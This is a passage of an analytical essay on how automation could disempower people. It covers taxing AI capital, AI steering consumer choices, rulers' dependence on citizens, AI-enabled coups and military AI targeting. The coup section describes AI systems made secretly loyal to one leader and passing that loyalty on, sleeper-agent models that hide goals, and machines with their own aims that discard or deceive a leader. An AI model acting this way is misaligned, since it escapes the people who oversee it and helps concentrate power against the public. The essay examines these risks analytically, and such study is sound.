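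The claim that people will own the machines also leaves open which people. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Most people who now live on wages would therefore get very little from the machines unless somebody shared the proceeds with them.

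### If the state shares the proceeds

Governments could pay everyone a universal basic income, a regular sum with no conditions attached. They could also give everyone universal basic capital, a stake in the economy's capital that pays an income. Growiec and colleagues compare the two. A fixed basic income would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy, so it has to rise with capital. The owners who pay for it would lobby to slow the increases. Basic capital grows automatically, but it works only if people cannot sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

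The choice of tax matters too. A "token tax" charges for each small unit of text that an AI model processes. Growiec and colleagues expect it to reduce inequality at first but later become irrelevant, because in their model hardware such as chips and robots eventually becomes the scarce factor and earns nearly all the income. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, unless the rich become unprecedentedly generous, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht asks what that conclusion assumes about matters such as how easily machines replace workers and who ultimately pays a tax. A purely national tax would give owners a reason to move their capital abroad.

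*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends taxing consumption once wages have dwindled. This stops working if AI systems use resources without any human buying anything, as they would in the production web. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%.

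In the wealth example, such a tax would slow the growth of the other wealth from 25% to 21% a year. By year 30 it would bring in about 218 a year, more than twice all the wealth that existed at the start. But if people spent the money as it arrived, they would still own only about 7% of all wealth. So a modest tax could make people extremely comfortable without giving them back much influence.

People who live on state payments funded by taxes on AI would depend on whoever collects those taxes. Unlike workers, they would have no labour to withhold. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Basic capital offers somewhat better protection, because taking away property usually looks worse than trimming a benefit, but a government that can create ownership stakes by law can also cancel them. Korinek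 and Lockwood favour setting up public investment funds and broad ownership of AI companies early, as insurance against uncertainty about where AI is heading. There is also a political reason to act early, since people can still bargain for a share while the economy needs their work.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes another blog, No Set Gauge, which compares the best case to a much richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, with AI in place of oil. In that case, everyone would have a great standard of living, but people without a lot of capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world.

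### When AI shapes what people want

People could keep all their money and still lose control of consumption if they let AI choose what they buy. Someone who buys the heat pump, pension and holiday that an assistant recommends is spending his own money according to the assistant's preferences. Sellers would soon learn to appeal to the assistant. Advertisers and friends have always influenced what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture forms many human preferences, but it would be new for machines to do much of this.

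The best evidence on how people defer to AI comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks. Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, for example by confirming an imaginary plot against them. It might make moral judgments for the user, such as whether a partner is "toxic". Or it might take over personal decisions and actions, for example by writing messages that the user sends word for word. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

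Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. People most often handed over decisions and actions about personal relationships, but frequently did so about careers and money too.

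Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018%, they had done something that didn't reflect their own values, often sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it immediately. These figures are probably too low, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice.

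In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Users rated the risky conversations more favorably than average. This could be a problem because companies train assistants partly on such ratings, using "preference models" that predict which replies people will like. The researchers tested one of these models on 360 prompts designed to invite bad replies. Picking the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

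The study is limited as evidence about society as a whole. It covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person defers to AI more over time. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI misleads people more than friends or other sources of advice do. It also defines disempowerment by whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values, rather than by how much freedom or money they have. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to the economy, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well. They did not test it.

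For the same reasons, the low rates are not very reassuring about consumption. Suppose an assistant gave ten million people sensible, polite advice to buy the same brand of heat pump. A rater reading the conversations one at a time would probably mark each one "none", even though the assistant's advice had determined which factories grew.

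## Force at home: why rulers have needed people

People who have lost their wages and most of their influence as customers can still vote for a government that taxes the machines' owners and shares out the money. That only helps if the government keeps holding elections and accepting the results after most voters have stopped producing anything it needs. In the past, rulers had practical reasons to listen to people: they lived on people's taxes, relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and risked a revolt if they went too far. According to premise 3, these pressures did more than goodwill to keep governments serving the public.

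### Taxes and the bargain behind them

The sociologist Charles Tilly compared European rulers to racketeers in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). By arithmetic he borrowed from the historian Frederic Lane, a prince who can hold off his enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million from them, keeps 25 million as tribute. Citizens who controlled the government would try to lower both the cost and the tribute, while a self-interested monarch would raise the tribute as far as he could.

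War made monarchs depend on their subjects. It cost far more than they owned, so they borrowed and taxed. France's debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion in 1715, or about eighteen years of royal revenue. Raising money on this scale took the cooperation of many people, who often resisted. When they resisted vigorously, according to Tilly, the authorities granted rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what rulers could do later.

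Many countries that became independent in the twentieth century got their weapons and military training from a foreign patron instead, so their rulers had less need to strike such bargains at home. Tilly observed that the armies of these countries easily overshadowed every other organisation and had strong incentives to seize power. An army of machines might have the same effect. But his account is a broad sketch, and being needed did not always make people free. Prussia raised a large army from a small population, and the effort militarised German society without making it democratic.

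Oil gives a better test because there are many more cases to compare. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy described "rentier states", whose governments receive large payments from abroad, mainly for oil. Such a government can grow without taxing its citizens and has money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers condensed the idea into "no representation without taxation", as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

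Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. From 1960 to 1979, states with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic, but after 1979 those without it were almost three times as likely. Ross argues that this gap opened because most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries during the 1970s, so their rulers began to receive money that foreign companies had kept.

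Smith and Waldner think the oil curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. When they correct for the bias they see in those cases, the evidence for a curse disappears. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies around the end of the last century, and oil may even have helped some new democracies become stable.

Experiments can separate the effect of taxation from the other differences between Kuwait and Portugal. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a property tax campaign in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large Congolese city, where the state had never before asked most residents for a formal tax. The share who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation, meaning attendance at town hall meetings or sending in evaluations of the government, rose by about five percentage points, or 31%. Since most residents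 still didn't pay, being asked for money was apparently enough to make people want a say. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which a "taxation" treatment led them to monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. Both experiments show citizens asking more of their government, but they don't show that a government concedes more in return, which matters most here.

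Oil is only a partial guide to how a state funded by AI profits would behave. The evidence that oil money does harm is strongest for dictatorships. For existing democracies, Ross found mixed results. Some studies suggest that oil makes them more stable, while others find no such effect, or find harm only where institutions are weak. It also seems to matter who receives the money first. If AI profits go to private shareholders, the government must still bargain with taxpayers, but there might be only a few thousand whose taxes matter, and they could demand representation for themselves alone.

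### Orders that need many people

A ruler who lives on oil money instead of taxes may still need people to pump the oil and serve in the army. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the Shah's government's income. In February 1979, after the Shah had fled, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and the government he had left behind fell.

A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a government orders the arrest of everyone who has protested against its energy plan. The order needs *n* people, including police officers, drivers, clerks and jailers. Each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and a single refusal stops the order. The chance of success is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.7% with 500 people, 37% with 100 and 82% with 20. A ruler who replaces 480 of the 500 people with machines therefore goes from almost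 certain failure to probable success, even though each remaining person is as likely to refuse as before.

The model overstates how much protection large numbers of people give, because few orders need everyone to obey. If the arrests can go ahead despite ten refusals, an order to 500 people succeeds about 99% of the time. Rulers can also replace people who refuse. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters. His superiors replaced him, and the army crushed the protests, killing at least hundreds of people. A court martial later sent Xu to prison. In Washington in October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still alerted the public, and Nixon resigned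 within ten months.

Refusals are also correlated. An average refusal rate of 1% could mean that nobody refuses on 99 occasions and everybody refuses on the hundredth. The order would then succeed 99% of the time, whether it needed 500 people or 20. Real soldiers fall somewhere between this case and fully independent refusal, since each watches what the others do. Their probability of refusing can also change quickly. In Petrograd on 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on a crowd and killed dozens of people. The next morning soldiers from the same regiment mutinied, other regiments joined them, and the tsar abdicated three days later.

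A small group can stop an order if no one else can carry it out. The men who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Cases like this are famous partly because the outcome was in doubt, so we can't infer from them how often troops refuse. They do show that refusals have sometimes decided who governs, and that rulers have had to worry about them even when most soldiers obeyed.

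### Does democracy depend on useful citizens?

Ben Garfinkel asked in *Is Democracy a Fad* (2021) what would happen to democracy if people lost their economic and military value. He first notes that states have existed for about five thousand years and that nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Democracy also spread for a while in ancient Greece before dying out, though other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer. One reader objected that Garfinkel gives no figures for how often two-century trends reverse. Without them, the record is a reason not to take democracy for granted, but weak grounds for predicting its decline.

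His stronger argument draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They hold that elites resist democracy because it means giving up power, but resist less when they are less afraid of the policies voters would choose or more afraid of revolt. Industrialisation reduced the first fear and increased the second. Peasants can divide up a landowner's estate, but workers who divided up a car factory would probably reduce its output, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also need educated workers, so they benefit when taxes pay for schools. Revolt became a greater threat as people moved to cities, where they could organise more easily, and as governments armed many of them in mass armies. Unrest also did more damage, because a stoppage in one place could hold up production in many others.

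Automation would undo most of this. Owners would gain nothing from educating people whose work they didn't need. Voters who lived on welfare might demand radical redistribution, which would be simpler than before because it would disrupt production less. Strikes and draft resistance would be useless, and if machines could suppress protests better than police officers can, rulers would fear revolt much less. Garfinkel thinks we may be living in a "valley" between industrialisation and widespread automation where conditions happen to suit democracy. He thinks there is about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years, assuming that people and states still exist then.

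The theory is hard to confirm, and Garfinkel accepts that it ignores culture and leaves many cases unexplained. India, for example, became a democracy while most of its people still worked the land. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review of why democracies arose and lasted, also finds that large-scale automation of labour and possible rises in inequality threaten them most. However, the review draws on existing explanations and does not test them afresh.

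Garfinkel may also overstate how much owners would have to fear from voters, given how little it would cost them to make everyone comfortable. That low cost is a good reason to expect owners to pay for social peace, but a much weaker reason to expect them to share power, since they could make the payments without giving people the vote.

### Coups without accomplices

Garfinkel describes a slow weakening of democracy, but a ruler who no longer needed soldiers or officials could also end it in a day. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this could happen. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts were rare in mature democracies, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The paper considers what could happen if AI systems surpass top human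 experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and control robots that can fully replace soldiers. It does not claim that AI had these abilities in 2025.

One danger is that machines could be openly loyal to a leader. A head of state is often commander-in-chief, so it can seem reasonable for military robots to follow his orders. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat rushes to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first if they conflict. The robots therefore carry out some of his illegal orders. He wouldn't need the whole army to seize power, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

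Machines could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might replace his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until it reached the systems the company sold to the army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect. Whether it stays easy to detect depends largely on whether the people looking for it have tools as good as those of the people hiding it.

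A third possibility is that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI use it to design weapons, build them in automated factories and fight the army from outside. This could happen even if the army had no robots. If it did have them, the group could hack them, and many of the robots might share the same flaws because the same AI had designed them. A president could also use such systems to find legal loopholes, watch opponents and win elections by large margins.

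The weakest assumption in this argument is exclusive access. Forethought accepts that rival companies, the legislature and the courts could expose a plot and resist it if they had AI of similar quality. It expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, because AI that improves AI could turn a short lead into a long one, and because governments may merge the leading projects for security. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show how large the lead would be or how long it would last. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without deriving a figure for it.

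In a coup of this kind, the leader's power is so complete because the machines obey him. A dictator today has to keep generals, police chiefs and engineers content, and each of them has some influence over him. A dictator with capable machines could dismiss even the allies who helped him to power. Most people would be as powerless as if the machines had acted for themselves, although strictly speaking humanity would not have lost control, because one person would still have it.

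A dictator has human needs, may care about some other people and can change his mind, while AI systems acting for themselves might have no use for people. Davidson nevertheless suggests in a forum post on the report, *AI-enabled coups*, that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI taking over. The death of a dictator has often given a country the chance to change course. According to Forethought, a coup leader might use AI to pursue his goals far into the future, which could remove that chance.

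The two dangers can also merge. A reply to the forum post points out that a person who attempts such a coup has to trust the machines, because most people oppose his plan and so he can't easily use them to keep the machines in check. Machines with aims of their own could help him take power and then discard him, or keep him for years as a figurehead who believes he is in charge.

### Could machines refuse, and would people still matter?

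Engineers could try to build machines that refuse illegal orders. Such machines might be better at refusing than soldiers in some respects, because they would have no families to threaten and no careers to protect, and a general could not shame them into firing. But copies of the same AI model would probably respond to an order in much the same way, so a thousand copies would give little more protection than one. If a leader found a wording that got one copy to obey an illegal order, nearly all of them would probably obey it.

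It is also hard to say what the machines should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law requires, and a leader with AI lawyers could prepare a persuasive case for his side. Engineers might train the machines to accept whatever the highest court decides, but that would effectively give the court an army. Today's military would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, as Forethought observes, but machines trained to defer to the court would support it. Whoever controls the training can also remove a refusal later, while a soldier's conscience is much harder to change.

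Rules requiring machines to obey the law could still make a coup much harder. They would protect less against the slower danger Garfinkel describes, because a government that no longer needed its citizens could legally take away their benefits, and perhaps their votes. A machine that refuses only illegal orders would enforce those laws, whereas soldiers and officials have sometimes refused legal orders.

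Another objection is that drones need people to mine the metal, make the chips, repair the motors and keep the power on, so the real *n* includes thousands of workers who never see the target. This is a serious obstacle to ruling by machine for long, as the Iranian oil strike suggests, but less of an obstacle to seizing power. A coup can be over in days, whereas a strike at a chip factory may take months to ground drones already in service. The workers may not know what their products are for, and a ruler could use armed drones to force them back to work. Their influence would disappear only when machines could do the physical work as well. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots would still need major technical progress to match people at every task.

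Democracy also rests on norms and law, and there is good evidence that these have some effect. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and rarely fight, yet governments work hard to win their support. Smith and Waldner find that political institutions and coalitions help explain why some oil states became democratic and others did not. This evidence counts against the idea that people keep their rights only while they are individually useful.

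The United States kept its democracy after ending the draft in 1973, but it still needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers, and could have called them up again. Its experience is therefore weaker evidence about a country where hardly anybody is useful. Pensioners keep their political rights after they stop working, but they share those rights with the working population, and a government that cancelled elections would have to face both groups. Norms also restrain rulers partly through the people who carry out orders. A president who wants to ignore an election result has to consider whether officers and officials will go along with it. If machines did their jobs, norms would still influence the president's own conscience and the people who built and programmed the machines. No country has yet had to find out whether that would be enough.

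## War: how command passes to machines

A government can take its time automating its police, but delay puts an army at war at a disadvantage. If one side needs an hour to find and hit a rocket launcher and the other needs five minutes, the slower side loses more soldiers. Competition should therefore reward those who delegate to machines more strongly in war than almost anywhere else. Armies already use AI to help choose targets.

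### From a satellite picture to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs military lorries outside a warehouse, and US commanders must decide whether to bomb it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the steps, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. (CENTCOM, or Central Command, runs US operations in the Middle East.) A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes. Planners use the database to write a war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders for the units involved.

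The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, speeds up several of these steps. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers information and proposes options for a person to approve. Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage. Anthropic's Claude has worked inside it, though accounts differ on Claude's role. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps an operator use Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) lists target identification among Central Command's uses of Claude.

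In the warehouse case, software first spots the lorries and connects the picture with other data, such as intercepted calls. An analyst can examine that picture, but not the thousands of others in which the software found nothing. The software then adds the warehouse to a list of proposed targets. An officer can ask how old the evidence is and whether anything contradicts it, though he will probably look for the answers in the same databases. The commander can reject the target or ask for another day of surveillance. After the launch, somebody may still have a few minutes to call off the strike. Finally, software compares pictures from before and after. They can show that the warehouse is gone, but people have to find out who was inside, and if nobody does, a strike on the wrong building counts as a success.

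### Choosing, approving, watching

At first, officers choose targets themselves and use software to search for evidence. Once the software proposes more targets than they could have found, they spend their time approving or rejecting its proposals. If even approval takes too long, the officers only watch, and the software acts unless somebody stops it.

Each change can look reasonable when it happens. A mobile rocket launcher might stop for ten minutes to fire. If a missile takes four minutes to reach it, an officer has six minutes to approve the strike. If the launcher crews learn to leave after five minutes, the officer has only one minute, and an army that still requires a six-minute review will miss every launcher.

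The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One person approving 1,000 targets in a day would have had 86 seconds for each. Fifty people working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff who started weeks before the war would have had longer. Press accounts of the war don't give the number of approvers, so it would have to come from military records.

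Targeting software can lead to more wrong strikes than the analysts it replaces, even if it is more accurate, because it proposes more targets. In an invented example, analysts find 100 targets a day and get 2% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so about one wrong strike gets through every five days. Software then proposes 1,000 targets a day and gets only 1% wrong, but the same reviewers have a tenth of the time for each target and catch half the errors. Five wrong strikes now get through every day. To keep catching 90% of the errors, the army would need to add reviewers as fast as the list of targets grew.

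Extra reviewers help less if they trust the software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. Linda Skitka and two colleagues demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. Students who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than students who had none. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

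Soldiers with lives at stake have made the same kind of mistake as students in a simulator. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. British investigators noted that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. This trust is hard to train away because the system is usually right. An officer who has approved 500 correct proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and checking it carefully will nearly always turn out to be a waste of time.

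### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a US airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to 175. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejected the findings, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not published its own findings.

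If the missiles hit what the planners aimed at, the mistake lay in the choice of target. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to a preliminary Pentagon finding reported by the New York Times and cited by Defense One. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators later found. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database, and its replacement was years behind schedule.

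Maven came in near the end of this chain. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder it is unclear whether anyone began this vetting.

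In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that people familiar with the campaign said humans were at fault. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was to blame, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final call. These statements may all be true, but they are little help in judging whether the people in charge had any real chance of noticing the mistake.

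Defense One argues that Maven let the targeting process run faster than people could validate the data. Speed is probably only part of the explanation, because staff had years to correct the record and did not. An officer who took a whole hour to check the school, but had only the official database to consult, would have found the same label that Maven used. More time would have helped only if he had used it to look for a different source, such as a recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019.

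For the same reason, more AI might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check every proposed target against public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check takes seconds and isn't affected by boredom. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also thinks that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In Minab that check was slow. An official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school, yet The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that officials put off an intelligence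 review.

### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

In spring 2026 a chatbot's wrong answer nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

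Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were preparing to board. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that it was based on the chatbot's answer and called off the boarding. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes one source who told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon offered no comment. The account depends on anonymous sources, and the claim that the report almost started a war is one source's opinion.

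The chatbot produced a false statement, as chatbots sometimes do, and nothing in the account suggests that it had any aim concerning the ship. It could not have launched aircraft itself, and its statement had an effect because people passed it on. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points to the report's familiar format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence. Readers of such reports can reasonably assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence, but in this case the format was the only sign that one had.

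The officials who stopped the boarding had effective control because they could find out where the claim came from and could still refuse to act on it. But they found out only at the last moment, and the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information that would have made them check sooner. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before.

### Why armies delegate anyway

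Commanders have good reasons for wanting these tools. Satellites, drones and intercepts produce far more data than analysts can read, so without software, often nobody would look at it. Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds and act before the enemy can react. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, credits faster intelligence with missions that would once have been impossible. He also warned that cheap AI fakes are making digital information harder to trust. That would make it harder for officers to find the independent evidence that could have saved the school.

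People without AI make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* recounts a more recent case, in which the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at friendly jets within about a minute and hit one. One of the first clear warnings was a radio call saying "Stop shooting at us." Maven should be compared with the hurried, fallible officers who usually make such decisions in war.

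In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the US military "AI-first". According to Schuler, it covers AI support for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the sequence that ends in a strike. Hegseth also wants to give AI tools to three million personnel. In March the deputy secretary ordered Maven moved to the Pentagon's central AI office, as part of making Maven a permanent programme with longer-term funding. Older principles still require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and US policy still requires people to select all targets.

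Fear of China is one of the main reasons given for adopting military AI quickly. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentised" warfare as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. It is much less clear what China has deployed. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* cites two experts who said that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military at all. A Chinese firm, Jing'an, says it used public ship and flight data to track more than 100 US warships early in 2026, but US officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This uncertainty does little to slow adoption, because an army that believes its rival is ahead will hurry even if it is wrong.

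In the examples so far, software proposes and people approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries have used narrow kinds for decades. Warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would often be too slow. Israel's Harpy drone can circle an area and dive on any enemy radar that switches on.

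In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards autonomy. A jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. By 2025 Ukrainian and Russian forces were using drones that lock on to a target the pilot has picked and finish the flight alone. A person still selects the target, so these are not strictly autonomous weapons. But software that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it could also help to pick one out. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had already made some attacks without an operator. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

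### Flash war

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. In a "flash war", the military equivalent, automated forces would respond to each other so fast that fighting would escalate before any leader had decided on it.

A simple model shows when automated defences would escalate a conflict. Two countries' systems answer each other's attacks within two seconds, each using *r* times as much force as it detects. After *n* responses, the force is *rⁿ* times its original level. If *r* is 0.8, the force falls to about a tenth of that level after ten responses and keeps shrinking. If *r* is 1.5, ten responses increase it 58-fold within twenty seconds.

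Machines can escalate a war without being programmed to. Suppose both governments order them to answer exactly in kind, so that *r* should be 1, but the sensors on each side overestimate incoming force by 20%. The real *r* is then 1.2. After twenty responses, which take 40 seconds, the fighting is 38 times as intense as when it began, and each side's records show that the other kept escalating. Human forces can make the same mistake, but if each response takes a day, leaders have nearly three weeks to notice and telephone each other.

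The stock market recovered in 2010 after an automatic rule paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Two armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can impose a pause on both. Each can build a pause into its own machines, but a force that stops firing while its enemy does not may lose heavily, so each side would want assurance that the other's machines will stop too.

No flash war has happened, and one is less likely than the model suggests because missiles and aircraft take minutes or hours to arrive, forces run out of ammunition, and most present-day systems need a person's approval to attack anything that isn't already attacking them. The risk is greatest where weapons are fast, close together and automatic on both sides, as drone swarms along a disputed border might be. Leaders might also consult AI models about how to respond, and Desmarais mentions a war-game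 study in which chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons.

In the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed them. Like the officials in the case of the Chinese ship, he had a reason to doubt the machine and enough time to act on it.

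### Whether approval amounts to control

US policy requires a person to select every target, and as far as anyone outside the inquiry knows, the military followed that policy in Minab. But effective control takes more than having a person select the target. Whoever approved the strike could have refused it but apparently did not understand what the building was, and nobody could reverse the strike. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets and that mistakes will follow.

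US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month alone, so we cannot infer from two well-documented failures how often approval fails. We would learn much more from how often officers reject Maven's proposals. If they reject one in ten, and later evidence usually proves them right, they are catching mistakes. If they reject almost none, either the software is nearly perfect or they are not really checking. An army could find out which by slipping known errors into the list, much as airports test their staff by projecting images of fake weapons on to X-rays of luggage. Until a military publishes such results, the claim that a human makes the final decision is evidence only that someone approves each strike, not that they control which targets are hit.

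People made the large decisions in the Iran war. President Trump ordered the attack, and no account suggests that software chose the war's aims. Software may still have influenced how leaders judged the war. Feldstein thinks they confused the speed and number of strikes with progress towards victory. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. Yet Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Generals made the same mistake long before AI, so it would be wrong to blame Maven for it, but a system that can always supply another thousand targets makes it easier to put off asking what the strikes are for.

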